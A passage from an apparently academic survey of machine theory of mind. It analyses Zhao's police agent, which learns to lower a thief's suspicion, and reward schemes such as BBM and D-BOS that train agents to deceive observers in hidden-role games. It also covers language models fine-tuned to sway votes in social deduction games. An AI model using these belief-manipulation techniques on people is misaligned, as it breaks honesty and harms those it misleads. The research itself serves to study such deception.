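The correction step also helps by moving a bad prediction back towards the estimation network's guess. But the estimation network also works from present positions, while the thief's belief depends on every heading the thief has seen. One route to a spot might leave that belief at 0.2 and another route to the same spot might leave it at 0.8, so the network can at best guess a value in between. Neither network's inputs include the police agent's current heading, which the thief uses to judge the police agent.

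The correction also comes too late to improve the police agent's current move. The agent chooses that move by comparing the beliefs that the kernel predicts for each option, before any new observation can correct them. The correction only gives the next prediction a better starting point. In Zhao's game, the estimates followed the thief's true belief closely, but the published curves are averages over many episodes, which can hide errors in individual ones.

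### The need for the observer's true beliefs

The estimation network learns from examples that pair an observation with the thief's true belief at that moment, and training reduces the gap between the network's estimate and that belief. Calculating Σ_o also requires the true beliefs. Zhao describes the form of the kernel network but not its training target. The natural choice is the thief's true belief one step later. A full training record would then list, for each time step, the positions, the police agent's action and the thief's belief before and after.

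A simulator can easily supply this record, because the thief is a program and its belief is a stored number. Zhao's training runs had 1,000 episodes of at most 100 steps, which allows up to 100,000 readings of that number. A real opponent provides no such readings. The police agent doesn't need the formula for the thief's suspicion, but it does need many examples of the formula's results.

The record also has to include varied actions and levels of suspicion. A police agent that always charges will collect no examples of what a thief concludes from a retreat, so the kernel for retreating will be a guess. Similarly, the network cannot learn how a nearly certain thief calms down if the thief has never been nearly certain in training.

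The problem of labels had come up two years earlier in *Machine Theory of Mind*, by Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind. Their network, ToMnet, has three parts. The character net summarises an agent's past games, the mental state net summarises the current game so far, and the prediction net uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next. The agents moved around a grid towards a favourite object, but had to visit another spot on the way. When they got there, the objects sometimes swapped places. If a swap happened out of an agent's sight, the agent kept heading for the old location. ToMnet, which received the whole grid as input, predicted this even when its training had included no swaps, although it exaggerated the effect of distant swaps on the agents.

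That result required no belief labels, but ToMnet predicted behaviour, and a planner could not read beliefs directly from those predictions. To get explicit beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict the reports. They did not expect this to scale, because real agents rarely share their beliefs so fully and nobody can predict another's beliefs about every aspect of the world. The reports also played no part in the agents' choice of moves, so the labels did not measure what drove the behaviour. As one remedy, the researchers suggest that an agent learn from its own mental states, to which it has better access, though such data may be biased.

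### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

Another substitute for labels is to work backwards from what an agent does. Inverse planning assumes that an agent acts more or less sensibly given its beliefs and goal, and then looks for the beliefs and goal that would make its actions sensible. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives the calculation for a goal g, beliefs b, actions a and world states s:

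$$P(g,b_{0:T}\mid a_{1:T})\propto\sum_{s_{0:T}}P(g)\,P(s_0)\,P(b_0\mid s_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t\mid b_{t-1},g)\,P(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_t)\,P(b_t\mid s_t)$$

The important factor is P(a_t | b_{t−1}, g), the probability that an agent with belief b_{t−1} and goal g would take the observed action a_t. If thieves rarely run from people they trust, seeing a thief run from someone suggests that the thief doesn't trust them. The other factors give the prior probability of the goal and describe how the world changes and how beliefs depend on it.

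However, behaviour may reveal only part of a belief. The direction in which Zhao's thief flees shows which stranger it suspects most, but the thief would flee the same way whether it assigned that stranger a probability of 0.9, or assigned it 0.4 and the others 0.3 each. A police agent would have to learn the probability some other way to work out how much more sideways walking it needs.

Han and Gmytrasiewicz (2018), in *Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs*, test how far such inference can go in the two-player tiger game. Earlier, Ida knew everything about Jon except his belief, but here she knows only which actions he can take, what he might hear, and that he tries to maximise his long-run reward. She has to learn eight numbers: his starting belief, two for how he thinks the tiger moves, two for how well he thinks he hears, and three for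 his payoffs. A particle filter keeps 2,000 guesses at all eight, spread evenly at the start, and gives more weight to those that fit what Ida hears.

After 50 rounds, the guesses clustered around the true values. They averaged 0.82 for Jon's hearing accuracy (the true value was 0.85) and −99.23 for his tiger penalty (the true value was −100). The method also predicted Jon's next action better than counting how often he had taken each action before. But how much Ida can learn depends on how Jon behaves. In another test, Jon earned as much for listening as for finding the gold, so he always listened. His actions were easy to predict, but Ida could learn little from them about his beliefs and payoffs, because many combinations would have produced the same actions. In a version of the work published at the NeurIPS conference, Han and Gmytrasiewicz also infer how many levels deep the other agent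 reasons.

Inverse planning still requires someone to specify the possible beliefs, goals and actions in advance. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to do this. The language model turns a description of a scene into a small formal model of the agent, including what it might want and what it can see, and a separate program then does the Bayesian inference. The tests included 78 scenes in which a student crosses a campus looking for a food truck. Across all the tests, the system's ratings of what agents believed and wanted matched people's ratings more closely than did the ratings of language models that answered directly. Because every test used human judgement as the standard, the results don't establish whether the system inferred agents' beliefs and goals correctly.

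A neural network can also treat beliefs as hidden quantities and learn whatever values help it predict actions. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) trains a model this way, without belief labels. The model often predicts actions as well as or better than methods that use such labels. According to the paper, the benchmarks it uses involve a single step and only a few possible beliefs, so there is little need to model how beliefs change. A quantity can also predict actions well without causing them, as with Harold and the south door.

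In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) test that difference directly. They simulate pedestrians who choose among 24 places and wrongly believe that up to five are closed. Their model separately estimates what a pedestrian wants and which places the pedestrian thinks are open, then predicts the pedestrian's destination from those estimates and the path so far. A researcher can therefore change the estimated belief and see whether the predicted destination changes.

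Beliefs were much harder to recover than desires, even with true labels from the simulator. The model correctly classified 76% of places as believed open or believed closed, but answering "open" every time would have scored at least 79%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of believed-closed places it found with the share of its "closed" answers that were correct, was 33%, while always answering "open" scores zero. Removing the belief estimate changed the accuracy of predicted destinations by no more than one percentage point. When Doering and colleagues marked a pedestrian's destination as believed closed halfway through its walk, the predicted probability of going there fell by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. Substituting a different desire had a far larger effect. A model can evidently predict behaviour well while estimating beliefs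 poorly, and an influencing agent that relied on such a model would predict little benefit from changing beliefs.

Data on real people lack the belief labels that a simulator supplies, so Doering and colleagues suggest looking for moments when beliefs probably changed. If travellers change their routes only after an operator announces a disruption, the timing is evidence of what they believed before and after. This evidence is weak for any one person, but it might be enough to train a model on data from many people.

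### From a learned model to a choice of action

Some networks learn to model the other agent while also learning to plan, using only reward as feedback. In *IPOMDP-Net*, Han and Gmytrasiewicz (2019) combine the nested particle filter and a planner in a single network, so that training on reward can adjust both. They tested it in random mazes where the agent scored by reaching a goal or catching another agent. After training on 10-by-10 mazes, it averaged −0.88 points in 16-by-16 mazes, while a network with a memory but no model of the other agent averaged −1.58. In the fixed tiger game, the two networks scored nearly the same, at 1.32 and 1.29.

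IPOMDP-net needs no belief labels, but its planner discards much of what the filter infers about the other agent. Before valuing an action, the planner sums over all possible models of that agent, which leaves only probabilities for the physical state. It then assumes that the planning agent will see the full state after its next move. A police agent with this planner could therefore track the thief's suspicion and still find no value in lowering it. Training on reward also doesn't ensure that the network learns an accurate model of the world. The filter's learned model of how the world changes was close to correct, but the planner's was quite different because training had introduced errors that compensated for the planner's simplifications. Han and Gmytrasiewicz call the resulting model "incorrect" but useful.

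Zhang and Doshi (2022), in *sIPOMDPLite-Net*, train a lighter planning network on expert demonstrations. The network builds on I-POMDP Lite and keeps its assumption that the other agent sees the whole state. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a learned model to choose among ready-made policies in *Overcooked*. Their network, trained on intention labels taken from the game, estimates what a new partner intends to do, such as fetch an onion. The agent then switches to the policy trained for partners of that kind. It adapts to its partner without trying to change what the partner thinks.

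| Model | What it learns from | What it does with the other agent's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao | True beliefs from a simulator, and reward | Predicts how each action will change them and uses this to choose |
| ToMnet | Behaviour, plus reported beliefs in one version | Predicts behaviour and reports |
| Han and Gmytrasiewicz's particle filter | What the agent hears in the game | Infers them and predicts actions |
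| IPOMDP-net | Reward | Tracks them, then plans on physical states alone |
| Zhang and Doshi | Expert demonstrations | Plans as if the other agent saw everything |
| Ying and colleagues | Scene descriptions and observed actions | Infers them |
| *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* | Behaviour | Infers hidden quantities and predicts actions |
| Doering and colleagues | True beliefs and desires from a simulator | Infers them, fixed for each walk, and predicts destinations |
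| Ni and colleagues | Intention labels from the game | Estimates intentions instead and picks a policy to suit |

Only Zhao's model uses predicted changes in another agent's beliefs to choose actions, but it is one of the models that need the other agent's actual beliefs as training labels. In principle, the police agent could instead use inverse planning to infer the thief's beliefs from when and where it runs, then train the kernel on those inferences. Any mistake in the assumed link between suspicion and flight would carry over to the kernel. If a suspicious thief sometimes stood still to see what the stranger would do, the police agent would infer that the thief's suspicion was low and wrongly learn that its last approach had not raised it.

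## Choosing actions for their effect on beliefs: the police and thief game

Predicting the thief's next belief helps the police agent only if the agent also has a value for each belief. Zhao's agent has four actions, each an acceleration in a different direction. It scores each action by adding the expected value of the next physical state to the expected value of the thief's next belief, then takes the action with the highest total.

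### A value in two parts

For a planning agent i among other agents j, the rule is

$$a_i^{*}=\arg\max_{a_i}\Big\{\sum_{s}\hat b_i(s)\,v_i(s)+\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_{s}\mathbb{E}\big[\hat b_j(s)\big]\,v_{ij}(s)\Big\}$$

Here "arg max" means the action that makes the expression in braces largest, and a hat marks a prediction for the moment after that action.

| Term | What it means in the chase |
|---|---|
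| b̂_i(s) | How probable the police agent thinks physical state s will be |
| v_i(s) | What being in that state is worth to the police agent |
| E[b̂_j(s)] | The probability it expects the thief to give to s, for example to "this stranger is police" |
| v_ij(s) | What it is worth to the police agent for the thief to be certain of s |

In the chase, the first part reduces to a value for the distance between the police agent and the thief. The second part needs only two values, one for the thief being sure that the agent is police and one for the thief being sure that it is a passer-by.

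Qi and Zhu had used a rule of the same form in *Intent-aware Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* in 2018. In their simulated town, each flying robot chose which building, entrance or crossroads to monitor. It scored each target by adding its own value for that target to a weighted sum of the probabilities that other agents were heading for each goal. A negative weight on two robots watching the same building would keep them apart. The probabilities were the robot's own beliefs about the others, so each robot adjusted to what it expected them to do. Zhao's second term instead depends on what the other agent believes, which gives the police agent a reason to change that belief.

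Both parts of Zhao's rule are linear, meaning they multiply probabilities by fixed values and add the results. Qi and Zhu note that in an ordinary POMDP with a fixed number of steps, a graph of the best achievable value against the agent's own belief consists of straight segments and never bends downward. Choosing the best of several linear scores gives the same kind of graph, so a linear score for each action is a reasonable approximation in that setting.

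A linear value is harder to justify for the thief's belief, because the thief's behaviour can change abruptly. The thief runs from whichever agent it suspects most. If its belief about the police agent falls from 0.9 to 0.7, it may keep running from the same agent, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.45 may make it run from someone else. A linear value makes the first change worth four times as much as the second. This matters less because the police agent does not observe the passers-by and cannot tell how suspicious they look. From the police agent's point of view, its chance of being the chief suspect rises gradually with the thief's belief.

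The rule also uses only the average of the police agent's second-level belief. It gives the same score whether the agent is certain that the thief's belief is 0.5 or thinks 0.1 and 0.9 are equally likely. Because the rule adds its two parts, it gives the thief's trust the same value at every distance, although trust is most useful at close range, where the agent can use it to catch the thief.

An I-POMDP planner would predict how the thief will act on its new belief. Zhao's agent uses two learned numbers instead of predicting which way the thief will run. This makes planning fast, but the numbers are specific to one thief. If the thief became slower, recognition would matter less, and the agent would have to learn new values.

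### When to retreat and when to approach

Suppose that being taken for police is worth −1.5 and being taken for a passer-by is worth −0.3. These weights are invented, though they lie in the range that Zhao's agent learned. If the thief's belief that the agent is police is p, the belief part of the score is

$$-1.5\,p-0.3\,(1-p)=-0.3-1.2\,p$$

The beliefs after each move come from the earlier example, where the thief starts at 0.5. Suppose also that a step nearer gains 0.1 when the thief is far away and 1.0 when it is close. A step back loses the same amount, and a sideways step leaves the distance unchanged.

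| Move | Thief's new belief | Value of that belief | Total, far away | Total, close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the thief | 0.68 | −1.12 | −1.02 | −0.12 |
| Sideways | 0.44 | −0.83 | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| Directly away | 0.23 | −0.58 | **−0.68** | −1.58 |

The agent retreats when it is far from the thief and attacks when it is close, even though its predicted effect on the thief's belief is exactly the same in both cases. With these weights, the agent retreats when a step closer is worth less than about 0.25, steps sideways when it is worth between about 0.25 and 0.29, and approaches when it is worth more.

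The switch comes earlier if the thief is already suspicious. A thief with a belief of 0.9 would move to 0.95 after an approach and 0.72 after a retreat, a smaller gap than between 0.68 and 0.23. The agent therefore approaches as soon as a step nearer is worth about 0.14. If the thief is almost certain, no single move changes its belief by much, so the agent has little reason to keep hiding. This calculation assumes that the agent predicts the thief's belief correctly, which its learned kernel may not do for a very suspicious thief.

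### Learning the values from reward

The police agent learns both sets of values from the game's reward, which is 1 for a catch and −0.1 for every other step. It gets no separate reward for hiding. Without discounting, a catch on the 20th step gives a total reward of −0.9, and 100 steps without a catch give −10.

Zhao uses an algorithm called true online TD(λ), where TD stands for temporal difference. In the linear form that van Seijen, Mahmood and colleagues (2015), in *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning*, describe, the value of a situation is a list of features multiplied by a list of weights. In the chase, the features are the predicted probabilities and the weights are the values v_i and v_ij. After each step, the agent compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the new situation:

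$$\delta=R+\gamma\,V(\text{new})-V(\text{old})$$

If δ is negative, things went worse than the agent expected, and the agent lowers each weight in proportion to its feature. Suppose the thief's belief was 0.8 for "police" and 0.2 for "passer-by", δ is −0.5, and the step size, which sets how fast the weights change, is 0.1. The weight for "police" then falls by 0.04 and the weight for "passer-by" by 0.01. If chases with a suspicious thief keep going badly, the agent learns to give suspicion a low value.

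The λ in the name controls how far back in time a surprise affects the weights. The algorithm keeps a fading record of recent features, so a catch also raises the weights for beliefs that the thief held several steps earlier. Older versions matched the theory behind this procedure only approximately and only for small step sizes. Van Seijen and colleagues made the match exact with two small changes to the update, and in their tests the new version learned at least as fast as the old ones in every domain.

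These learned values estimate all future reward, so the agent takes later rewards into account even though it searches only one step ahead. It can accept a short-term loss because a trusting thief has usually led to a better result later.

### The experiment

Zhao built the game in the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, a flat simulated world with continuous positions and discrete time steps. Agents accelerate and can collide, and an agent that crosses one edge reappears at the opposite edge. Zhao trained each method for 1,000 episodes of at most 100 steps and repeated the training 10 times.

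In the slow-thief setting, the thief accelerates less than the police agent, so a simple chase is enough. In the fast-thief setting, the thief can easily outrun a chaser. Zhao does not report the speeds, but a related game gives an idea of how much speed matters. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017), three predators chased prey in the same kind of world. They touched the prey an average of 11 times per episode when it was 30% faster than they were, and 0.2 times when it was twice as fast.

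Two of the rival police agents did not learn. One always moved toward the thief, and the other wandered like a passer-by.

A third used MADDPG, which Lowe and colleagues introduced. In MADDPG, each agent has an actor network, which chooses actions from the agent's own observations, and a critic network, which scores those actions during training. The critic can use every agent's observations and actions, which helps because the other agents may be learning at the same time. After training, the agent uses only the actor.

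A fourth used MToM, a theory-of-mind method from *The Minds of Many* by von der Osten, Kirley and Miller. MToM predicts opponents' actions by modelling their strategies with nested beliefs, and it groups similar opponents together. According to Zhao, it models beliefs about policies but not about the state of the world, so it does not represent the thief's doubt about who the police agent is.

Zhao also tested a version of the new agent that received the thief's true belief at every step. This version still had to learn the value of each belief but did not have to estimate the thief's belief, so comparing it with the full agent shows how much performance the full agent loses through estimation.

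Against the slow thief, all the learned methods did about equally well and typically caught it within 20 steps. The thief's belief changed differently under each method, but this made no difference to the results because the thief could not get away even when it had correctly identified the police agent.

Against the fast thief, the results were very different:

| Police agent | Approximate success rate |
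|---|---|
| Zhao's belief-aware agent | Close to 100% |
| MADDPG, MToM and the direct chaser | 60% |
| Random walker | 40% |

MADDPG and MToM both ended up chasing greedily, and the thief recognised them and fled. With 10 training runs for each method, a gap of about 40 percentage points is unlikely to be chance. The world is small enough, or the episodes long enough, that even a random walker bumped into the thief 40% of the time, and chasing added only 20 points. The belief-aware agent had to make the thief stop avoiding it, and could then take advantage of how common collisions already were.

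### Whether the agent lowers suspicion on purpose

Zhao concludes that the agent intentionally changes the thief's beliefs. Here, "intentionally" means that the agent chooses actions because of their predicted effect on those beliefs. Three of Zhao's measurements are relevant to this conclusion.

The first is how the thief's belief changed during an episode. The fast thief's belief fell sharply at the start with the belief-aware agent, and more slowly with the random walker. Under the illustrative update used earlier, a random walker also looks less suspicious to the thief over time, because it spends less time heading for the thief than a police agent is supposed to. But one step directly away reduces suspicion about as much as five steps of random movement do on average. Deliberate retreat would therefore produce a steep early fall that random movement would not.

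The later parts of these curves are harder to interpret. Each curve averages the last 20 training episodes of the 10 runs, and episodes appear to drop out of the average once the police agent catches the thief. Zhao attributes a late decline in the slow-thief curves to this, since only the failed episodes remain after about 20 steps. The early fall in the fast-thief setting can't be explained this way, because few episodes can have ended by then.

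The learned values are the second piece of evidence. The agent valued being taken for police less than being taken for a passer-by, both when it was given the thief's true belief and when it had to estimate that belief. Its value for distance was high when the thief was very close and nearly flat when the thief was far away. The worked example has the same pattern, which makes the agent retreat at long range and charge at short range. The distance values reached about 4, although a single catch earns only 1, so they are better read as relative weights than as forecasts of reward.

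Third, the agent's estimates of the thief's belief were accurate on average. If they had been poor, the agent might have succeeded for some reason unrelated to its belief model.

The agent's design supports the conclusion more strongly than its behaviour does. For each action, Zhao's agent predicts the thief's resulting belief and adds the value of that belief to the action's score. In this game, the thief's belief decides whom it runs from, so lowering its suspicion has the effect that the score implies. The learned value therefore reflects more than an association between suspicion and failed chases.

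The direct chaser also provides a rough test of what the belief term contributes. Without that term, the agent would score actions only by distance, and since it values being close, it would nearly always approach, as the direct chaser does. The direct chaser succeeds about 60% of the time. Zhao did not run the cleaner test of training the same agent with its belief values fixed at zero.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

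The experiment shows that the complete agent beats the alternatives Zhao chose. It is less clear that modelling beliefs explains this result, because the agent had several other advantages.

One is memory. Every method received only the current positions of the police agent and the thief, not the past movements that shaped the thief's belief. Zhao's agent carries its estimate of that belief from step to step, which serves as a memory. The policies in Lowe and colleagues' own experiments had no memory, and Zhao does not mention adding any.

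A network with memory might have learned to hide without an explicit model of the thief's belief. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, built agents with a general-purpose memory and compared them with methods specialised for particular kinds of hidden information. The general agents learned faster and reached better final scores in 18 of 21 environments. The researchers attribute much of the weakness that earlier studies found in such agents to design choices, such as whether the actor and critic share a memory and how much of the past they receive. In the police game, an agent with memory could at least have recorded its own movements, which the thief uses as evidence.

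Zhao's agent also had better information during training, because it learned from the thief's true beliefs as well as from reward. MADDPG could have used the same information, since its critic can receive extra facts about the state during training. Zhao gave the true beliefs to one version of the new agent but to none of the other methods, so the results don't show how much of the advantage came from the information and how much from the way the agent used it. To score the next physical state, the agent must also predict where each acceleration will take it. Zhao does not explain where those predictions come from, and MADDPG has no model for making them.

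Too little training may also have held MADDPG back. Zhao's 1,000 episodes contain at most 100,000 steps. Lowe and colleagues report results for one of their games after 25,000 episodes. *Effective Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Control with Relative Entropy Regularization* (2023) also trains MADDPG in this kind of world for 25,000 episodes of 25 steps each, or 625,000 steps. Lowe and colleagues update their networks once every 100 steps. Zhao does not report MADDPG's settings, but at that rate its agent would have had at most 1,000 updates. The belief-aware agent did learn quickly, but a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

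There is good evidence that MADDPG can learn to mislead an opponent when training goes well. In a game that Lowe and colleagues call "physical deception", two cooperating agents know which of two landmarks is the target, and an adversary does not. The agents are rewarded when one of them is near the target and penalized when the adversary is near it. They learned to cover both landmarks so that their positions did not reveal the target. Against an adversary that also used MADDPG, the agents reached the target 94.4% of the time and the adversary 39.2%. When the agents instead used DDPG, an older method whose critic has no access to the other agents' actions, they reached it 68.9% of the time and the adversary 59.0%.

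No agent in that game had an explicit model of the adversary's beliefs. Their task was easier in one respect than the police agent's, because their reward directly penalised the adversary's success. Results in the game depend heavily on the learning algorithm. In the 2023 comparison, MADDPG ended with an average return of −0.36 in physical deception. The paper's own method, which changes how the policy learns, scored 47.02 and overtook the others within 2,000 episodes. MADDPG's failure to hide from Zhao's thief is therefore weak evidence about what reinforcement learning can do without a belief model.

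### A thief that never suspects a trick

The result's main limitation is that the thief follows one fixed rule in training and in the final measurements, and always assumes that police head towards it. Under the illustrative update, a police agent can exploit this assumption. If the agent takes two steps directly away, the thief's belief that it is police falls from 0.5 to 0.08, and three steps straight back raise that belief only to 0.46. The agent is now one step closer and slightly less suspicious than when it began, and it can repeat the manoeuvre until it is close enough to attack.

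Zhao's thief uses only headings, so it doesn't notice, as a person would, that the same stranger keeps getting nearer. A thief with a correct model of the police agent's behaviour could not be misled on average, however the agent walked. In *Deceptive Path Planning*, Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025) let the observer reason strategically about a mover's hidden destination. They find that strategies that account for this reasoning have advantages over methods that optimise only one side.

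The wrap-around world may provide another loophole. An agent that walks away from the thief for long enough crosses the edge and arrives on the thief's other side, so it loses less ground by retreating than it would in an open field. Zhao does not say whether the thief accounts for the edge when judging a stranger's direction. If it doesn't, a police agent could approach by the short route while appearing to walk away.

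Lowe and colleagues warn that an agent trained against one competitor can learn to beat it very well but fail when the competitor changes. To address this, they train each agent with several policies and pick one at random for each episode. In physical deception, adversaries trained this way stayed at the target for an average of 5.55 time steps against agents with a single policy, and 4.44 against agents that had also trained with several. Zhao could have run a similar test by varying how strongly the thief expects police to head towards it, or by having some thieves treat a retreating stranger as suspicious.

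The thief is also unsure about only one yes-or-no fact for each stranger, so the police agent has to predict a single probability for each. Zhao's equations allow more possibilities and more observers, but the experiment doesn't test either. With two observers who have different evidence, the agent might need to move in opposite ways to reassure them. The police agent also has no practical way to make a passer-by look guilty, since it doesn't observe them.

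Finally, the agent compares only the four beliefs that could follow its next move. It learns that trust is useful in general, but its learned values can't represent a specific plan, such as retreating for three steps so that the thief will be relaxed when a passer-by blocks its escape. To find that plan, the agent would have to predict a sequence of beliefs and the thief's response to each one. The additive value makes the problem worse because it can't represent that the thief's trust will be more useful in three steps than it is now.

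### Later versions

The police and thief study does not seem to have been published beyond the thesis. The 2019 draft it was based on was submitted to the International Conference on Machine Learning. Dblp's *Siyuan Qi*, the bibliography page of the project's lead researcher, listed no published version as of November 2025, and no independent replication has been found.

A later paper from the same laboratory, *Emergence of Theory of Mind Collaboration in Multiagent Systems* (Yuan, Fu and colleagues, 2021), also starts from the difficulty of representing beliefs about beliefs in a planner, but it applies theory of mind to collaboration rather than to the chase. The near-100% success rate therefore comes from one implementation, one simulated world and one thief.

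## Looking several belief updates ahead in hidden-role games

Zhao's police agent looks one belief update ahead and has one observer. In a hidden-role game, where players infer one another's secret roles from behaviour, an agent usually has several observers, and some may be on its own side. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies games such as *Mafia*, in which a minority team (the mafiosi) knows who is on which side and the majority (the villagers) does not. The villagers want to share information with teammates but not with enemies, and the mafiosi want to pass for villagers.

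The earliest method here comes from *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018), which trains an agent, Alice, who knows the goal of a game. A second agent, Bob, has to infer the goal by watching her. Alice maximises her reward plus β times the mutual information between her goal and her actions, which measures how much the actions reveal about the goal. The designer chooses a positive β to make her signal her goal or a negative β to make her hide it. She needs no model of Bob, but she can't account for what a particular Bob can see or work out.

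### A reward for misleading observers

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, reward an agent for misleading specific observers. In their method, Bayesian Belief Manipulation (BBM), the agent estimates what an observer believes about its role and calculates how much an action would change that belief:

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_{*}(a\mid h)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a\mid h)\,P(z)}$$

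Here π_z(a | h) is the probability that a player with role z takes action a in situation h, π_* is the same probability for the agent's true role, and P(z) is the observer's current belief in role z. Aitchison and colleagues call ρ the Bayes factor. The observer's new belief in the true role is its current belief multiplied by ρ, and the agent earns a bonus of −log ρ.

Suppose an observer believes with probability 0.5 that a certain player is a spy, and the player is one. Spies take a certain action with probability 0.6, and innocent players take it with probability 0.2. The observer expects the action with probability 0.4, so if the spy takes it, ρ is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the belief rises to 0.75. The spy receives a penalty, a bonus of −0.41. If the spy instead takes the only other action, which spies take with probability 0.4 and innocent players with probability 0.8, the belief falls to 0.33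 and the bonus is 0.41.

The situation h is the agent's estimate of what the observer thinks the agent can see. For instance, a soldier's shot at a hidden target is incriminating only if the observer knows that the soldier could see the target. Aitchison and colleagues train a network to predict directly what each observer would expect the agent to do in each role. The network learns to match the other agents' own predictions, and the agent no longer needs it once training ends.

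If the observer knows exactly how each role behaves, the bonus cannot be positive on average. The spy in the example takes the incriminating action 60% of the time, so its average bonus is −0.08. It can raise this to zero at most, by behaving exactly like an innocent player. Like Zhao's thief, it needs an observer with mistaken expectations to earn more.

Without discounting, the bonuses over a game sum to the logarithm of the ratio of the initial belief to the final one. An agent that maximises total reward can therefore accept some suspicion now to reduce it later. But the bonus is the same whether or not the observer is about to act on its belief, and it always favours concealment.

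Aitchison and colleagues tested BBM in *Rescue the General*, a game they designed. Four blue soldiers know which direction the general is in and must drag the general to the edge of the map, which takes two of them. One red soldier has to find and shoot the general, and one green lumberjack scores by harvesting trees. Only the red soldier can see which team any soldier in view is on.

The researchers trained four sets of agents with the bonus for red and four without it. Blue players gave an average probability of 0.617 to players' true roles when red received the bonus and 0.707 when it did not. Guessing from the size of each team would have scored 0.659, so the researchers conclude that blue would have done better with no observations. That is uncertain, because the 95% interval around 0.617 runs from about 0.54 to 0.70, which includes 0.659. With the bonus, red's average score improved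 from −8.71 to −7.21. Since red loses 10 points for a rescue, blue must still have rescued the general in more than 80% of games.

Without the bonus, red never learned to deceive, but green did, perhaps because red was imitating green and blue had become hostile to anyone who looked green. The game's reward can therefore lead an agent to deceive, but not reliably.

Language models have a similar difficulty when they learn only from winning and losing. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on several hidden-role games. In *Avalon*, the average reward (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) rose from 0.23 to 0.39, but its mean over training was only 0.25. In *Werewolf*, it peaked at 0.88 and ended at 0.38. Narrower rewards worked better. One model rewarded for identifying each player's team from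 an *Avalon* transcript improved its accuracy from 0.55 to 0.78. Models also learned to influence votes when the reward measured that influence directly.

### Bayes' rule as a step in training

Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, use the game's reward but give the agent more help in learning from it. Their method, D-BOS, learns how valuable each set of observer beliefs is, then calculates how a small change in the agent's policy would affect those beliefs. This requires a derivative, so they write Bayes' rule as a softmax, which exponentiates each number before rescaling:

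$$b_{t+1}=\operatorname{softmax}(\ell_t+\log b_t),\qquad \ell_t^{z}=\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,z)$$

Here b is the observer's belief about the agent's role, and ℓ lists the log-probability of the agent's action under each role. θ stands for the weights of the policy network, which takes a role as one of its inputs. In the spy example, the softmax turns the two entries into 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, then rescales them to 0.75 and 0.25, exactly as Bayes' rule does. The derivative is

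$$\frac{\partial b_{t+1}^{z'}}{\partial \ell_t^{z}}=b_{t+1}^{z'}\left(\mathbb{1}[z'=z]-b_{t+1}^{z}\right)$$

where the bracketed 1 equals one if z′ and z are the same role and zero otherwise. For the belief in the true role, the slope is b(1 − b), or about 0.19 when b is 0.75. If spies became 10% more likely to take the action, the observer's belief after seeing it would be about 0.02 higher.

D-BOS looks k updates ahead by taking k consecutive moves from a recorded game and applying the formula to each in turn. Three incriminating actions raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.90, then 0.96. A second network, the belief critic, then evaluates the final beliefs. It receives what the agent sees at that point and the estimated belief of every observer, and it learns to predict the reward the agent will collect from then on.

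The agent otherwise learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and limits how far each update moves the policy. D-BOS calculates one gradient for each batch of play, g, which points towards policies that lead to less valuable beliefs. It then subtracts an equal share of g at each of PPO's M steps:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\left(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{PPO}}+\frac{g}{M}\right)$$

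Here α is the step size. The critic's values, learned from the game's reward alone, determine whether the agent reveals or conceals its role. The correction favours beliefs closer to the truth if the agent does better when observers recognise its role, and concealment if being recognised makes it lose games.

D-BOS looks ahead only in training. During play, the agent follows its policy, whereas Zhao's agent compares possible beliefs before every move. D-BOS gives credit for a useful belief to all k moves that led to it. Each window contains only moves that the agent actually made, so D-BOS doesn't search for a plan such as three retreats followed by an attack.

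The gradient also treats those moves as fixed. A spy can lower suspicion by taking the incriminating action less often. It can also change what observers infer from each action, because D-BOS assumes that they know its policy. The gradient covers only the change in inference. Suppose the spy reduces the probability of the incriminating action from 0.6 to 0.5. That action now raises the belief to 0.71 instead of 0.75, but the alternative leaves it at 0.38 instead of 0.33. Weighted by the old action probabilities, the average belief barely changes, from 0.583 to 0.582. Taking the incriminating action less often would lower the average to 0.54 even if observers drew the same inferences as before, but PPO has to learn that from the game's reward. This may help explain why Sane and colleagues find that the shaping signal in complex games can be small or noisy compared with PPO's own gradient.

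### Shaping what an opponent learns

D-BOS belongs to a family of methods called opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its policy with regard to how it changes what other agents learn or infer. *LOQA* (2024) credits the idea to Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which steers another agent while it learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, start from two agents with policy weights θ₁ and θ₂. An ordinary learner improves its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂) as if the other agent would stay the same. A LOLA agent instead considers its reward after the other agent's next learning step:

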